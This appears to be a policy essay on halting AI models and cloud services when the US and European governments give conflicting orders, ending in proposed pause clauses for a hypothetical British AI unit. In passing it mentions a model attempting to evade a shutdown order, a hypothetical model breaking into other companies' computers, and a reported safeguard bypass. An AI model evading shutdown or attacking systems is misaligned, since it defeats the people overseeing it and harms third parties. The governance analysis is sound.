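American cloud companies now offer European governments local units designed to keep working even if the US government orders the parent to cut Europe off, much as Nexperia's managers in China kept a factory running after they had stopped obeying head office. A cloud company rents out computers and software over a network, and many businesses use AI models this way. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Philippe Latombe, who chaired a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence in 2026. In the Gulf, the US government has tried to keep influence over American AI chips in Emirati data centres.

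The inquiry's report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026), describes a possible American halt order. Washington would use export controls to stop the sale, support and maintenance of American software in Europe, and customers would lose access to data and applications on American clouds. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the inquiry that the chance of this was extremely low or nil, because a company with so much invested in Europe would be committing suicide. That investment gives Microsoft good reason not to want such an order, but Chatelain doubts that American companies would have much freedom to disobey one, since even large European banks follow American sanctions.

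### Microsoft's promise to go to court

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government's order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, using every legal avenue. It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, which would make the commitment binding on the American parent and all its subsidiaries. At an Atlantic Council event in Brussels, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called an order to halt European operations "exceedingly unlikely".

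A promise to contest an order is weaker than a promise to disobey it. If Microsoft sued in an American court and lost, it would have to stop serving its European customers even though it had kept its promise to them. It might have to stop before the court ruled, since a judge could leave the order in force during the case, as American judges did with the penalties on Dresser in 1982.

The promise also covers orders from "any government anywhere in the world". If a European government ordered Microsoft to halt a dangerous AI model on the company's European servers, and this counted as suspending cloud operations, Microsoft would have a contractual duty to contest the order. That government could presumably waive the clause in its own contract, but other governments' contracts would still contain it.

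Microsoft also committed to having a board made up only of European nationals, and operating under European law, oversee its European data centres. The announcement does not say that Microsoft would give up the right to replace these directors, as Leonardo largely did with the proxy holders at DRS. It also does not give the board control over software updates or customers' log-ins. If the directors controlled only the buildings, they could refuse to switch off the power, but Microsoft could still block customers from logging in.

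The other commitment applies if Microsoft loses in court. Microsoft would store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland, and European partners would have the legal right to use the code if a court required Microsoft to suspend services. The location is sensible because neither the United States nor the European Union has territorial power in Switzerland. But to run the services, a partner would also need machines, customers' data and engineers who understood the code. In April 2025 Microsoft was already making continuity arrangements for two locally run clouds, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, and said it would pursue them for its much larger public cloud. Thirteen months later, de Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft was still developing such arrangements with several European partners.

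Microsoft can disconnect a foreign government body. In September 2025 Brad Smith told employees, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft made that decision itself, after allegations in The Guardian. An order from Washington would require much the same technical steps on a larger scale.

### What the companies said under oath

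Six weeks after Microsoft announced its commitments, two of its French executives appeared before a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. A senator asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without French consent. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not. A US law lets the authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. Microsoft's position was "If we are compelled, we provide the data", according to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*.

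Carniaux was asked about handing over data, so he did not admit that Microsoft would shut down a service on Washington's orders. But the legal position is similar. Microsoft promises to challenge both kinds of order, and its executives gave no reason to think it would defy a final ruling on either.

Members of the National Assembly raised the subject again on 13 May 2026, when executives of all three companies testified under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that Cyrielle Chatelain, who wrote the inquiry's report, asked whether they would have to hand over French data if an American judge approved the demand and all appeals failed. De Bilbao said Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public body, and had disclosed a private company's data once in three years. Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical, since AWS had never supplied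 such data and often had no technical means of reading it. Only Google's representative, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, answered directly, saying that his company cooperates with judges, whether French, American or Chilean. Chatelain took the answers from Microsoft and AWS to mean that they would have to hand over the data.

The technical defence works better against a demand for data than against a halt order. If a customer holds the only encryption key, Microsoft cannot read the customer's files, but it may still be able to stop the service the customer uses to open them.

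### The prosecutor's email

The closest thing to a test came at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. On 15 May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, forcing him to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (reposted on a Nexa mailing list, 2025).

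Microsoft (2025) replied that "at no point" had it ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, later went further and told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company then apologised and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

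The public record therefore does not settle who disconnected Khan, but both sides agree that the court kept its service and that one official lost access after an American sanction. Microsoft's promise to fight orders suspending "cloud operations in Europe" might not apply to a case like this, because the cloud kept operating for everyone else. A government that wanted to stop one European laboratory from using an American AI model could similarly sanction the laboratory and leave the data centre alone.

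The United States later sanctioned several of the court's judges, including Nicolas Guillou of France. Geraud de Lescazes confirmed at the May hearing that Guillou could not open a Gmail account, even as a private individual.

A 1996 EU regulation lets the European Commission list foreign sanctions laws that European companies must not obey. Listing the American sanctions on the ICC would give a local unit a legal duty to refuse to apply them, which is stronger than a promise by its parent. The Commission used this power against American sanctions on Iran in 2018 but has not used it for the ICC. Chatelain reports that France, Belgium and Slovenia favour doing so, while other governments fear new American tariffs. Opponents also argue that companies would face punishment on both sides of the Atlantic. French diplomats told the inquiry that the rule would shield companies because they could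 cite it in American courts, but Dresser's similar defence in 1982 did not persuade the Reagan administration.

### Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud

AWS has gone further than Microsoft in separating a unit that it still owns. Its European Sovereign Cloud opened in January 2026 with data centres in Brandenburg, Germany. A German parent company and three German subsidiaries run it, and their managers are EU citizens who must act in the cloud's best interest, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. The subsidiaries own the machines and employ staff who live in the EU, according to AWS's website. An advisory board has three Amazon employees and two independent members.

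The local staff also have a full copy of the source code. Julien Lépine of AWS told the French inquiry that the staff could install it and maintain it over time, and that the company's statutes provide for this. Amazon's *Built, operated, controlled, and secured in Europe* says the cloud could run "indefinitely" without a connection to the rest of the world. DIGIT reports that AWS also said it could continue if the United States restricted software exports.

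If all this is right, the German unit could keep operating after a halt order from Washington, but it is less clear whether its managers would be free to do so. Shareholders in a German company of this type can normally give its managing directors instructions and dismiss them. Company statutes can restrict this, but an owner with enough votes can usually change the statutes. The managers could refuse an illegal instruction, but closing a service isn't illegal in itself. No government agency has to approve their replacements, as one does for the proxy holders at DRS.

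AWS promises customers 12 months' notice before it ends any of the cloud's services. A customer could cite this promise in a German court if Amazon closed the cloud without notice. Chatelain warns that the promise might be invalid if it prevented the company from carrying out a presidential order. She also argues that American orders extend to an American company's foreign subsidiaries and their employees, however the company arranges its management. A Dutch court rejected that view during the 1982 pipeline dispute, so a German judge would not have to accept it.

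The Dutch government commissioned a legal study of the cloud from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which concluded that American sanctions were unlikely, but certainly not unthinkable, as a cause of the service being suspended. Ministers told parliament that the cloud therefore did not offer full sovereignty (Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026)). When AWS's David cited the study in Paris, he mentioned only its finding that such events were improbable, but added that he was not saying they would never happen.

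CIO Platform's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud investigated for SLM Rijk* (2026) notes that the study did not examine AWS's technical measures. When the cloud opened, Germany's cybersecurity agency had not yet tested whether it could run while disconnected, according to heise online's *Amazon's EU Cloud*. The evidence that the cloud can run disconnected indefinitely therefore came mostly from AWS itself.

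### Local owners with American technology

Some European companies run American cloud technology themselves, which takes the American parent out of the ownership.

| Operator | Owner | American supplier's role | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleu (France) | Orange and Capgemini | Microsoft supplies technology and owns no shares | Microsoft's cloud and office software, physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud |
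| S3NS (France) | Thales, with Google holding 5% | Google supplies technology and has an observer on the board, with no vote or veto | Google's cloud technology, with AI services due by the end of 2026 |
| Delos (Germany) | SAP | Microsoft supplies technology | A cloud for German public bodies, in German data centres with German staff |

The French state also supervises its two operators more directly than any government supervises Amazon's unit. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud to clouds that can hold sensitive data. To qualify, an operator must be able to keep the service running with its own skills and cannot be American-owned. S3NS obtained a three-year qualification in December 2025, while Bleu was still waiting for one in May 2026.

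An American halt order would bind Google, but Google could not make S3NS obey it. Google delivers each update to a secure quarantine server, and Thales alone decides whether to install it. Thales can also read the source code. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google does not know what happens to an update after delivery, and that it owns 5% of S3NS but has no right to enter. If France ordered S3NS to switch off an AI model that Washington wanted to keep running, Google could not keep the model online, because the machines and staff would be in France.

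Local owners may still choose to follow American orders. Guillou told the inquiry that two French companies, the insurer AXA and MSH International, had stopped reimbursing his medical costs without telling him. The treatment took place in Europe, and neither the payments nor the parties had any link to the United States. He thought the companies wanted to protect their American business. Thales, Orange and Capgemini also do business in the United States, and a threat to that business might persuade their boards to stop a service that no American law could make them stop.

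### How long a cloud lasts without updates

If the supplier received a halt order, S3NS or Bleu would still have working software, but Google or Microsoft would no longer repair it. SecNumCloud does not protect against this. Thales has publicly promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates fail. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told the inquiry that systems without updates do not stop overnight, and that the risks would take six months or more to become serious.

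Chatelain cited a more worrying estimate from ANSSI, that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit an unpatched flaw. Other specialists had told her 24 hours. Limantour replied that most attacks need a chain of weaknesses, and defenders can block one link without an update. Both could be right, because a cloud might run for a year but become unsafe for hospital records much sooner. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director, thought Europe's situation would quickly become untenable without updates.

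Local engineers could write repairs themselves if they had the code and understood it. AWS says its European staff have learned to maintain the software, which should give Amazon's unit an advantage. Google has promised its ordinary cloud customers access to its code if it has to interrupt their service, but Geraud de Lescazes admitted that customers would need engineers to use it and that this would not be simple.

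Google and Microsoft also sell systems, including AI systems, that run on a customer's premises with no outside connection, so neither company can switch them off remotely. A hospital with such a system could keep using the AI model it already had, but it would depend on the supplier for a safer version.

### Microsoft, G42 and the chips in Abu Dhabi

American influence in the United Arab Emirates begins with what the local operator needs to buy. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Brad Smith joined G42's board. Because American officials had been worried about G42's links to China, the two companies signed an assurance agreement, negotiated in close consultation with both governments.

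Microsoft described some of the terms of its deal with G42 to Reuters in May 2024. G42 would check who was using Microsoft's technology, and would not let Chinese companies use it to train AI models. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could claim damages through arbitration in London, without relying on Emirati courts, and could pursue G42's assets in other countries. Microsoft was thus left to enforce promises that mattered mainly to the American government, somewhat as TikTok's draft agreement relied on Oracle. However, damages would arrive long after an emergency, and the right to claim them does not let Microsoft switch anything off.

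Smith also told Reuters that a later phase might involve exporting model weights, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted access. The companies would need the US Department of Commerce's permission for sensitive exports.

That permission gives Washington more direct power. Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Department of Commerce said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the Emirates would tighten safeguards against chips reaching other countries. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

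The approvals that followed were smaller. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the country, and that licences granted in September allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later that month the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

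The department keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders cannot read the exact rules on users and inspections. A programme it created in September 2024 to approve foreign data centres suggests what it looks for. Applicants had to identify their customers, explain how they would secure the site, and agree to regular reporting and to on-site reviews by American officials.

### Stopping a model in Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi

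The Department of Commerce can suspend or revoke an export licence without warning. This would block chips that had not yet shipped, and could make spare parts and repairs hard to get, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. Washington's threat therefore weakens as G42 gets the chips it needs.

A company that accepts a licence with conditions has agreed to them in advance, which gives Washington the consent it arguably lacked in the Dresser case. If the company lets a forbidden customer use the chips, the department can penalise it and forbid American companies to service the machines.

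Washington can act more quickly against a data centre that Microsoft operates in the Emirates, by ordering Microsoft to stop the service. Microsoft's promise to contest such orders covers only Europe. The Emirati government could send officers to keep the building open, but to keep the service running it would need people who could run the software, and perhaps passwords that Microsoft held elsewhere. If G42 ran a site with its own staff and a copy of the model, Washington would have to rely on threatening to cut off future supplies, which is slower.

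The European units would respond differently because they are designed around who gives instructions. If S3NS's directors refused an American order, the service could keep running that day, though a shortage of updates would cause problems later. The directors of Amazon's unit might also refuse, but Amazon could try to replace them. Local directors and copies of the code can't supply more chips, so an American export ban would eventually affect a cloud in Frankfurt as it would one in Abu Dhabi.

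If the Emirati government wanted a model stopped and Washington wanted it to keep running, American officials could threaten to withhold chip licences but could not use them to restore the service. The Emirates could close the site or cut off its electricity. Washington could then refuse to license the next shipment of chips, which would punish the Emirates by leaving the country with even less computing power.

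## Applying the cases to an AI unit that receives two orders

No published British final order covers an AI developer, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose Alder, an AI developer in California, buys Briar, a laboratory near London with 150 staff. Briar adapts Alder's newest model for British hospitals and runs it under licence on its own machines, so it has a copy of the model weights. Alder keeps the original weights in California and a back-up in a rented data centre in Norway.

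A minister clears the purchase with a final order that copies conditions from real orders. Briar's directors need security clearance, like Ultra's. A government observer attends board meetings, as at Gardner Aerospace. Briar must keep its engineers, machines and technical capability in Britain, as Oxford Ionics must. The order names both companies, but Alder still owns every share and can replace any director with another cleared person. No clause covers halting the model or orders from another government.

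| Hypothetical situation | Who has a duty to obey | Who can carry out the order | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington orders the whole group to stop, and London gives no order | Alder; Briar's duty is disputable | Alder in California, Briar's engineers in Britain | Hours, if Briar cooperates |
| London orders Briar to stop, and Alder wants to continue | Briar, and Alder if it does business in Britain | Briar's engineers, or someone the minister appoints | An hour with a halt clause, probably days without one |
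| Washington orders a stop, and London orders Briar to continue | Alder under American law, Briar under British law, and perhaps Alder under both | Briar can keep its own copy running; Alder can withhold log-ins, updates and money | Minutes if Briar needs Alder's log-ins, otherwise perhaps months |
| Both order a stop, and a copy is in Norway | Alder and Briar | Each company at its own site; in Norway, whoever controls the machines | Hours at the known sites, with no limit for a lost copy |

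### Washington orders a stop and London gives no order

Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the Californian developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June and covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, HSF Kramer (2026) reports. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

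Alder could close its own service about as fast, but it would have to ask Briar to switch off the London copy. Briar's directors could agree without clearly breaching the final order, because a switched-off model near London is still in Britain. They probably would, since refusing would put them in conflict with their owner with no British order to protect them.

It is less certain that American law would require them to. The June letter required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that export law applies most clearly to model weights, so Washington could probably forbid Alder to send Briar a new model. But Briar already has a copy of the current model, and running it is not clearly an export.

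To stop Briar, the American government might need its broader theory from June that giving someone access to a running model counts as an export. Mayer Brown points out that the department's own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the new theory "a considerable stretch", but adds that the government could point to distillation, which means training a rival model on an existing model's answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, but the controls lasted only 18 days, so the courts had little time to rule on them.

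A nationality rule also works badly for a ring-fenced unit. Nearly all of Briar's cleared directors and engineers would be British, so an order on the June terms would bar them from using the model, even to repair it. Rozenshtein raises the same problem for foreign researchers at Anthropic. The department exempted those employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. If developers learn to check nationality quickly, the next order of this kind might cut off only non-Americans.

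### London orders a stop and Alder wants to continue

Briar would have to obey a British order, and the machines and most of the people who run them would be in Britain. The observer might be able to tell officials whether the model was off. If the managers refused, the minister could vary the final order to put someone else in charge.

Making a halt order could take longer than carrying it out. If the final order had a halt clause, an official could call Briar and expect the model to be off within an hour. Without that clause, the minister would first have to vary the order, and officials would probably need several days to collect evidence and hear from the companies.

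Meanwhile, Alder could connect the hospitals to its copy in California the same afternoon. The British government had this weakness in mind when it rejected a general shutdown power. The minister could then order Alder not to serve British customers, but Alder might risk the fine.

A halt confined to Britain would still help if the fault was in Briar's adapted version or if the main danger was to British patients. It would help much less against a model that was attacking computers around the world.

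### Washington orders a stop and London orders Briar to continue

Britain had reasons to want this in June. The ban covered cyber defenders from allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says Downing Street spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption and reportedly heard that there was "zero chance" of one. British ministers could only ask, because Anthropic controlled the models, whereas they would be able to give Briar orders.

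The minister would first have to add a duty to keep the model running, because the existing order only restricts where the capability is. American law would then bind Alder and British law would bind Briar. Alder might have to obey both governments, with no rule for which order takes priority. It could defend disobeying either order by citing the other, but that defence did not help Dresser.

The practical result would depend on what Briar needed from California. If hospital staff logged in through Alder's system, Alder could stop the service in minutes. If Briar ran its own log-ins, Alder would have to use slower methods:

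- It could stop sending security fixes, which would make the service more dangerous for hospitals each week.
- It could stop paying. If Briar cost £3 million a month and had £9 million in the bank, it could last three months, or longer if the hospitals' fees or a government loan covered the gap.
- It could dismiss the directors, but their replacements would need clearance, so Alder could not install a manager from California that evening.

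Any Americans on Briar's staff might also face prosecution at home for helping to keep the model running. If enough British engineers stayed, Briar could probably keep operating for a while, as Nexperia's Chinese unit did after rejecting its head office's instructions.

The American halt could therefore fail for months at Briar. That could be good or bad, depending on how dangerous the model was, which could be hard to know. In June David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said the method had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. A minister deciding whether to order Briar to continue would have had to choose between these accounts over a weekend.

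### Both order a stop and a copy is in Norway

If both governments wanted the model off, Alder and Briar could turn it off at their own sites within hours. Alder's engineers could also lock or erase the Norwegian back-up if Alder controlled it.

Suppose instead that Alder had licensed that copy to a Norwegian company, which ran it on its own machines. Alder could threaten to sue. The British order would not apply to a company that did no business in Britain. The American government could forbid Americans to supply the company, but could not switch off the company's machines. The Norwegian government could send officers to the building if its law gave it the power, so the British and American governments, though they agreed, might both depend on Norway's.

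If a copy were stolen, officials might not know which building to enter. An openly released model would have thousands of copies, and current American policy does not try to recall them. The White House's framework for reviewing new models explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once developers have released them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### What American law may add

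In June the Department of Commerce used export rules that Congress had not written with running models in mind, and the main American procedure for reviewing models is voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and in October Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

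In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". His best evidence is that in June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch in July. Such a review could delay the next model Briar gets from California, but it happens before release, so it would not help anyone stop a model Briar was already running.

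The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July, comes closer. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A shutdown could be ordered for reasons including ten deaths, $100 million of economic damage, or a model's attempt to evade a shutdown order. Companies would have to be able to stop a model and cut off users' access, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and could pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order.

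Under that penalty, Alder could owe $600 million if London made Briar continue for 30 days and an American court held Alder responsible, even though Alder had tried to prevent it. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A bill meant to cover foreign subsidiaries should therefore cover them explicitly. It should also excuse a parent that has done everything it can.

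Senator John Kennedy announced another shutdown bill in September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators of both parties doubted at the time that Congress would pass anything soon. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, compares three major proposals, none of which is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

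- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The July version would already have included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Alder might then have to wait for Washington before Briar's hospitals could have the next version.
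- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the British order places an observer at Briar. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so Alder might have to pay for harm that Briar's copy did after Alder had ordered it to stop. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of these proposals would settle what Briar should do if a British minister disagreed. Other proposals might prevent Briar from getting the weights at all. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. An administration that agreed would probably want a say in whether Alder could keep a full copy of its best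 model near London, however carefully Britain had vetted the directors.

### Five tests for a ring-fenced unit

An agreement for Briar could borrow some of its terms from existing arrangements, but none of them covers everything an AI unit would need.

| Case | Can the supervising government order a stop at will? | Does a rule decide which order prevails? | Can people at the unit stop the work? | Can they continue without the parent? | Does the arrangement control copies abroad? |
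|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo DRS | No, but its proxy holders can pause work | Partly: they must put the American interest first | Yes | Largely | Only for protected information |
| US Steel | No, it can only veto closures | Partly: idling without consent is void | Yes, though often unlawfully | Not at Granite City, which needs slabs | Irrelevant to steel |
| TikTok's 2022 draft | No, only after listed events | ByteDance must satisfy the American agencies | Yes, with Oracle | For a time, without the right to alter the code | For users' data, but not for ByteDance's code |
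| British final orders | Not in the published conditions | No published rule | Yes | It varies | Only where the holder has a listed tie to Britain |
| Nexperia | No, the Dutch minister could only block or reverse decisions | No | Yes, in both halves | Yes, after months of rebuilding | The Dutch order covered the whole group but failed in China |
| S3NS | No published power | No published rule | Yes | For about 12 months | No, Google keeps its own software |

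The people at the unit can stop the work in every case, because stopping needs little more than access to the machines. Continuing is harder, since it takes supplies, repairs and money. TikTok's temporary stop is the nearest thing to a halt clause.

The TikTok draft has the clearest rule on conflicting orders, but it favours one government and leaves the company to deal with the other. Microsoft's promise to fight halt orders in court is even weaker.

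Copies of the weights held abroad are the largest gap. Copying hardly mattered at US Steel, because a blast furnace can't be duplicated and sent to another country, but at Briar a second copy could make an otherwise perfect halt useless. The TikTok draft's rules on deleting users' data would not solve this, because Alder would need to keep its weights for its own business.

### Independence cuts both ways

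A laboratory that can refuse its parent's bad instructions can also refuse good ones. Suppose Alder's engineers find that the model has started breaking into other companies' computers. If Alder controlled every copy, one team could shut them all down. But Briar's directors would have their own passwords, and a British official might tell them to wait until the hospitals had made other plans.

The problem grows with the number of units. If Alder has ring-fenced laboratories in five countries, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a stop within a day, the chance that all five agree in that time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. One laboratory that kept running might be enough for the attacks to continue.

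However, a parent's master switch is useful only if the parent is willing to use it. If the British government is worried and Alder is not, a British director with a legal duty and the right passwords is far more useful to the minister than a promise from Alder. With local units, each government also knows whom to call. Without Briar, officials might have to find the model in Britain by tracing it through customers and rented machines.

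Some independence also protects against a home state that stops a model for poor reasons. Conner warns that a president who controls access to AI models could favour one company or punish another. Foreign governments have noticed the danger. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report that Politico cites. War on the Rocks argues that unpredictable pauses drive developers and governments towards Chinese models. A British hospital that switched to one would be beyond Alder's reach, so Washington might keep more influence by giving Briar some protection.

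The argument against a unit's independence is much stronger when independence lets the unit continue than when it lets the unit stop. An agreement could therefore make it easy for either government to stop the unit and difficult to keep it running over an objection. The drawback is that either government could interrupt the hospitals' service, perhaps by mistake.

Switching to an older model would reduce that loss. In June Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many customers could presumably have used one of them. If British law required Briar to keep a hospital service running but did not require the newest model, Briar could often obey both governments. The hard cases would be those where only the newest model could do the job.

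### Developers that avoid a ring fence

Alder could have avoided the final order by opening its own London office instead of buying Briar, because neither Britain's investment law nor CFIUS's powers generally cover a laboratory that a foreign developer builds and staffs itself. A developer could also hire Briar's engineers one by one, although the investment law might apply if the developer bought their software too.

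The American government can also impose conditions through classified contracts and chip export licences. A developer that sells only to the public can do without the contracts, and Britain cannot use export licences to impose conditions on an American developer that already has plenty of chips.

The gaps leave out some of the most important developers:

- A domestic developer with no foreign owner has no foreign parent to separate it from. Its government would need an ordinary law on AI safety.
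- A laboratory that changed hands long ago, such as DeepMind, may be beyond review.
- A company that serves British customers from California has no British unit, so a minister has no local board to address.
- A developer that releases its weights openly gives up control of the copies. A ring fence round its offices would not affect people who had already downloaded the model.

Voluntary commitments do not fill these gaps. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan on independent audits and internal controls in September. A British minister could not enforce a moral commitment made to Washington.

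A country could pass an AI equivalent of the Dutch Goods Availability Act, which applies without a purchase or a contract. It could also bar hospitals from buying from developers that lack an independent local unit. A country with a small market would have to use such powers carefully. The New Statesman (2026) warned in June that nationality-based bans may already make it less worthwhile for American companies to hire in London. A strict British rule would give them another reason to leave.

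### Clauses for an AI agreement

The following terms for Briar would deal with most of the problems in the four situations. The time limits are only suggestions.

1. Two cleared engineers are on call at all hours. Each can stop the model alone, and both governments have their telephone numbers.
2. A named official in either government can order an emergency pause. Briar carries it out within an hour, and it lasts for up to 72 hours. During that time an order to stop takes priority over an order to continue.
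3. After 72 hours Britain decides whether Briar restarts the model. If the model has harmed people or computers outside Britain, it stays off until testers from both governments agree that it is safe.
4. A pause ends all use of the model, including by Briar's own staff, and all further training. Briar keeps one sealed copy for investigators, because the governments can still agree to erase it later but cannot bring an erased copy back.
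5. Briar keeps an older model ready for the hospitals, one that neither government has objected to. Its continuity duty covers the hospital service and not any particular model.
6. Alder and Briar keep a register of every copy of the weights, with its location and the people who can run it. Anyone who receives a copy must accept the same pause clause. Outside auditors check the register.
7. Briar runs its own log-ins and holds six months' running costs in a British bank. Alder continues to supply security fixes during a dispute, and Washington licenses them in advance.
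8. Washington also gives Briar's cleared staff standing permission to stop and repair the model, whatever their nationality.
9. Alder cannot dismiss a director during a dispute without the minister's consent.
10. Briar practises a full stop twice a year while officials from both governments time it.

The weakest clause is the register, because auditors cannot prove that nobody has an unlisted copy. The 72-hour limit may also seem far too long to a hospital and far too short to an American official who fears a worldwide attack. The exception for harm abroad addresses part of the American concern by giving Washington's testers an effective veto, which some British ministers would dislike.

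Britain would also need to know enough about the model to disagree intelligently. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the institute reportedly did not get access to that model before its release in September, although similar American organisations did. The agreement should therefore let the institute test any model before Briar runs it. If the unpublished American framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments, the two governments would have to resolve that conflict before Alder signed.

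Britain could put many of these terms in a final order if it could show that each addressed a risk from the purchase. Washington could attach matching conditions to a licence for sending the weights to London. Alder would then have consented to the American terms, and British law would impose the British ones, but neither document could bind the other government.

The two governments would need their own written arrangement for that. Each would promise to warn the other before giving an order, or within an hour of giving it if there was no time, and to share the evidence with officials cleared to see it. In June the American letter gave no details of the security concern, and the Department of Commerce does not publish such letters, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Both governments would promise not to punish either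 company for obeying a 72-hour pause. A government could break these promises in a crisis, but its officials would at least know whom to consult.

Under these terms, a letter like Anthropic's would reach Briar at 10:21 on a Friday night in London. The engineer on call would have the newest model off by 11:21, and the hospitals would switch to the older one. Ministers would then have until late on Monday evening to examine the American evidence and decide whether Briar should restart.
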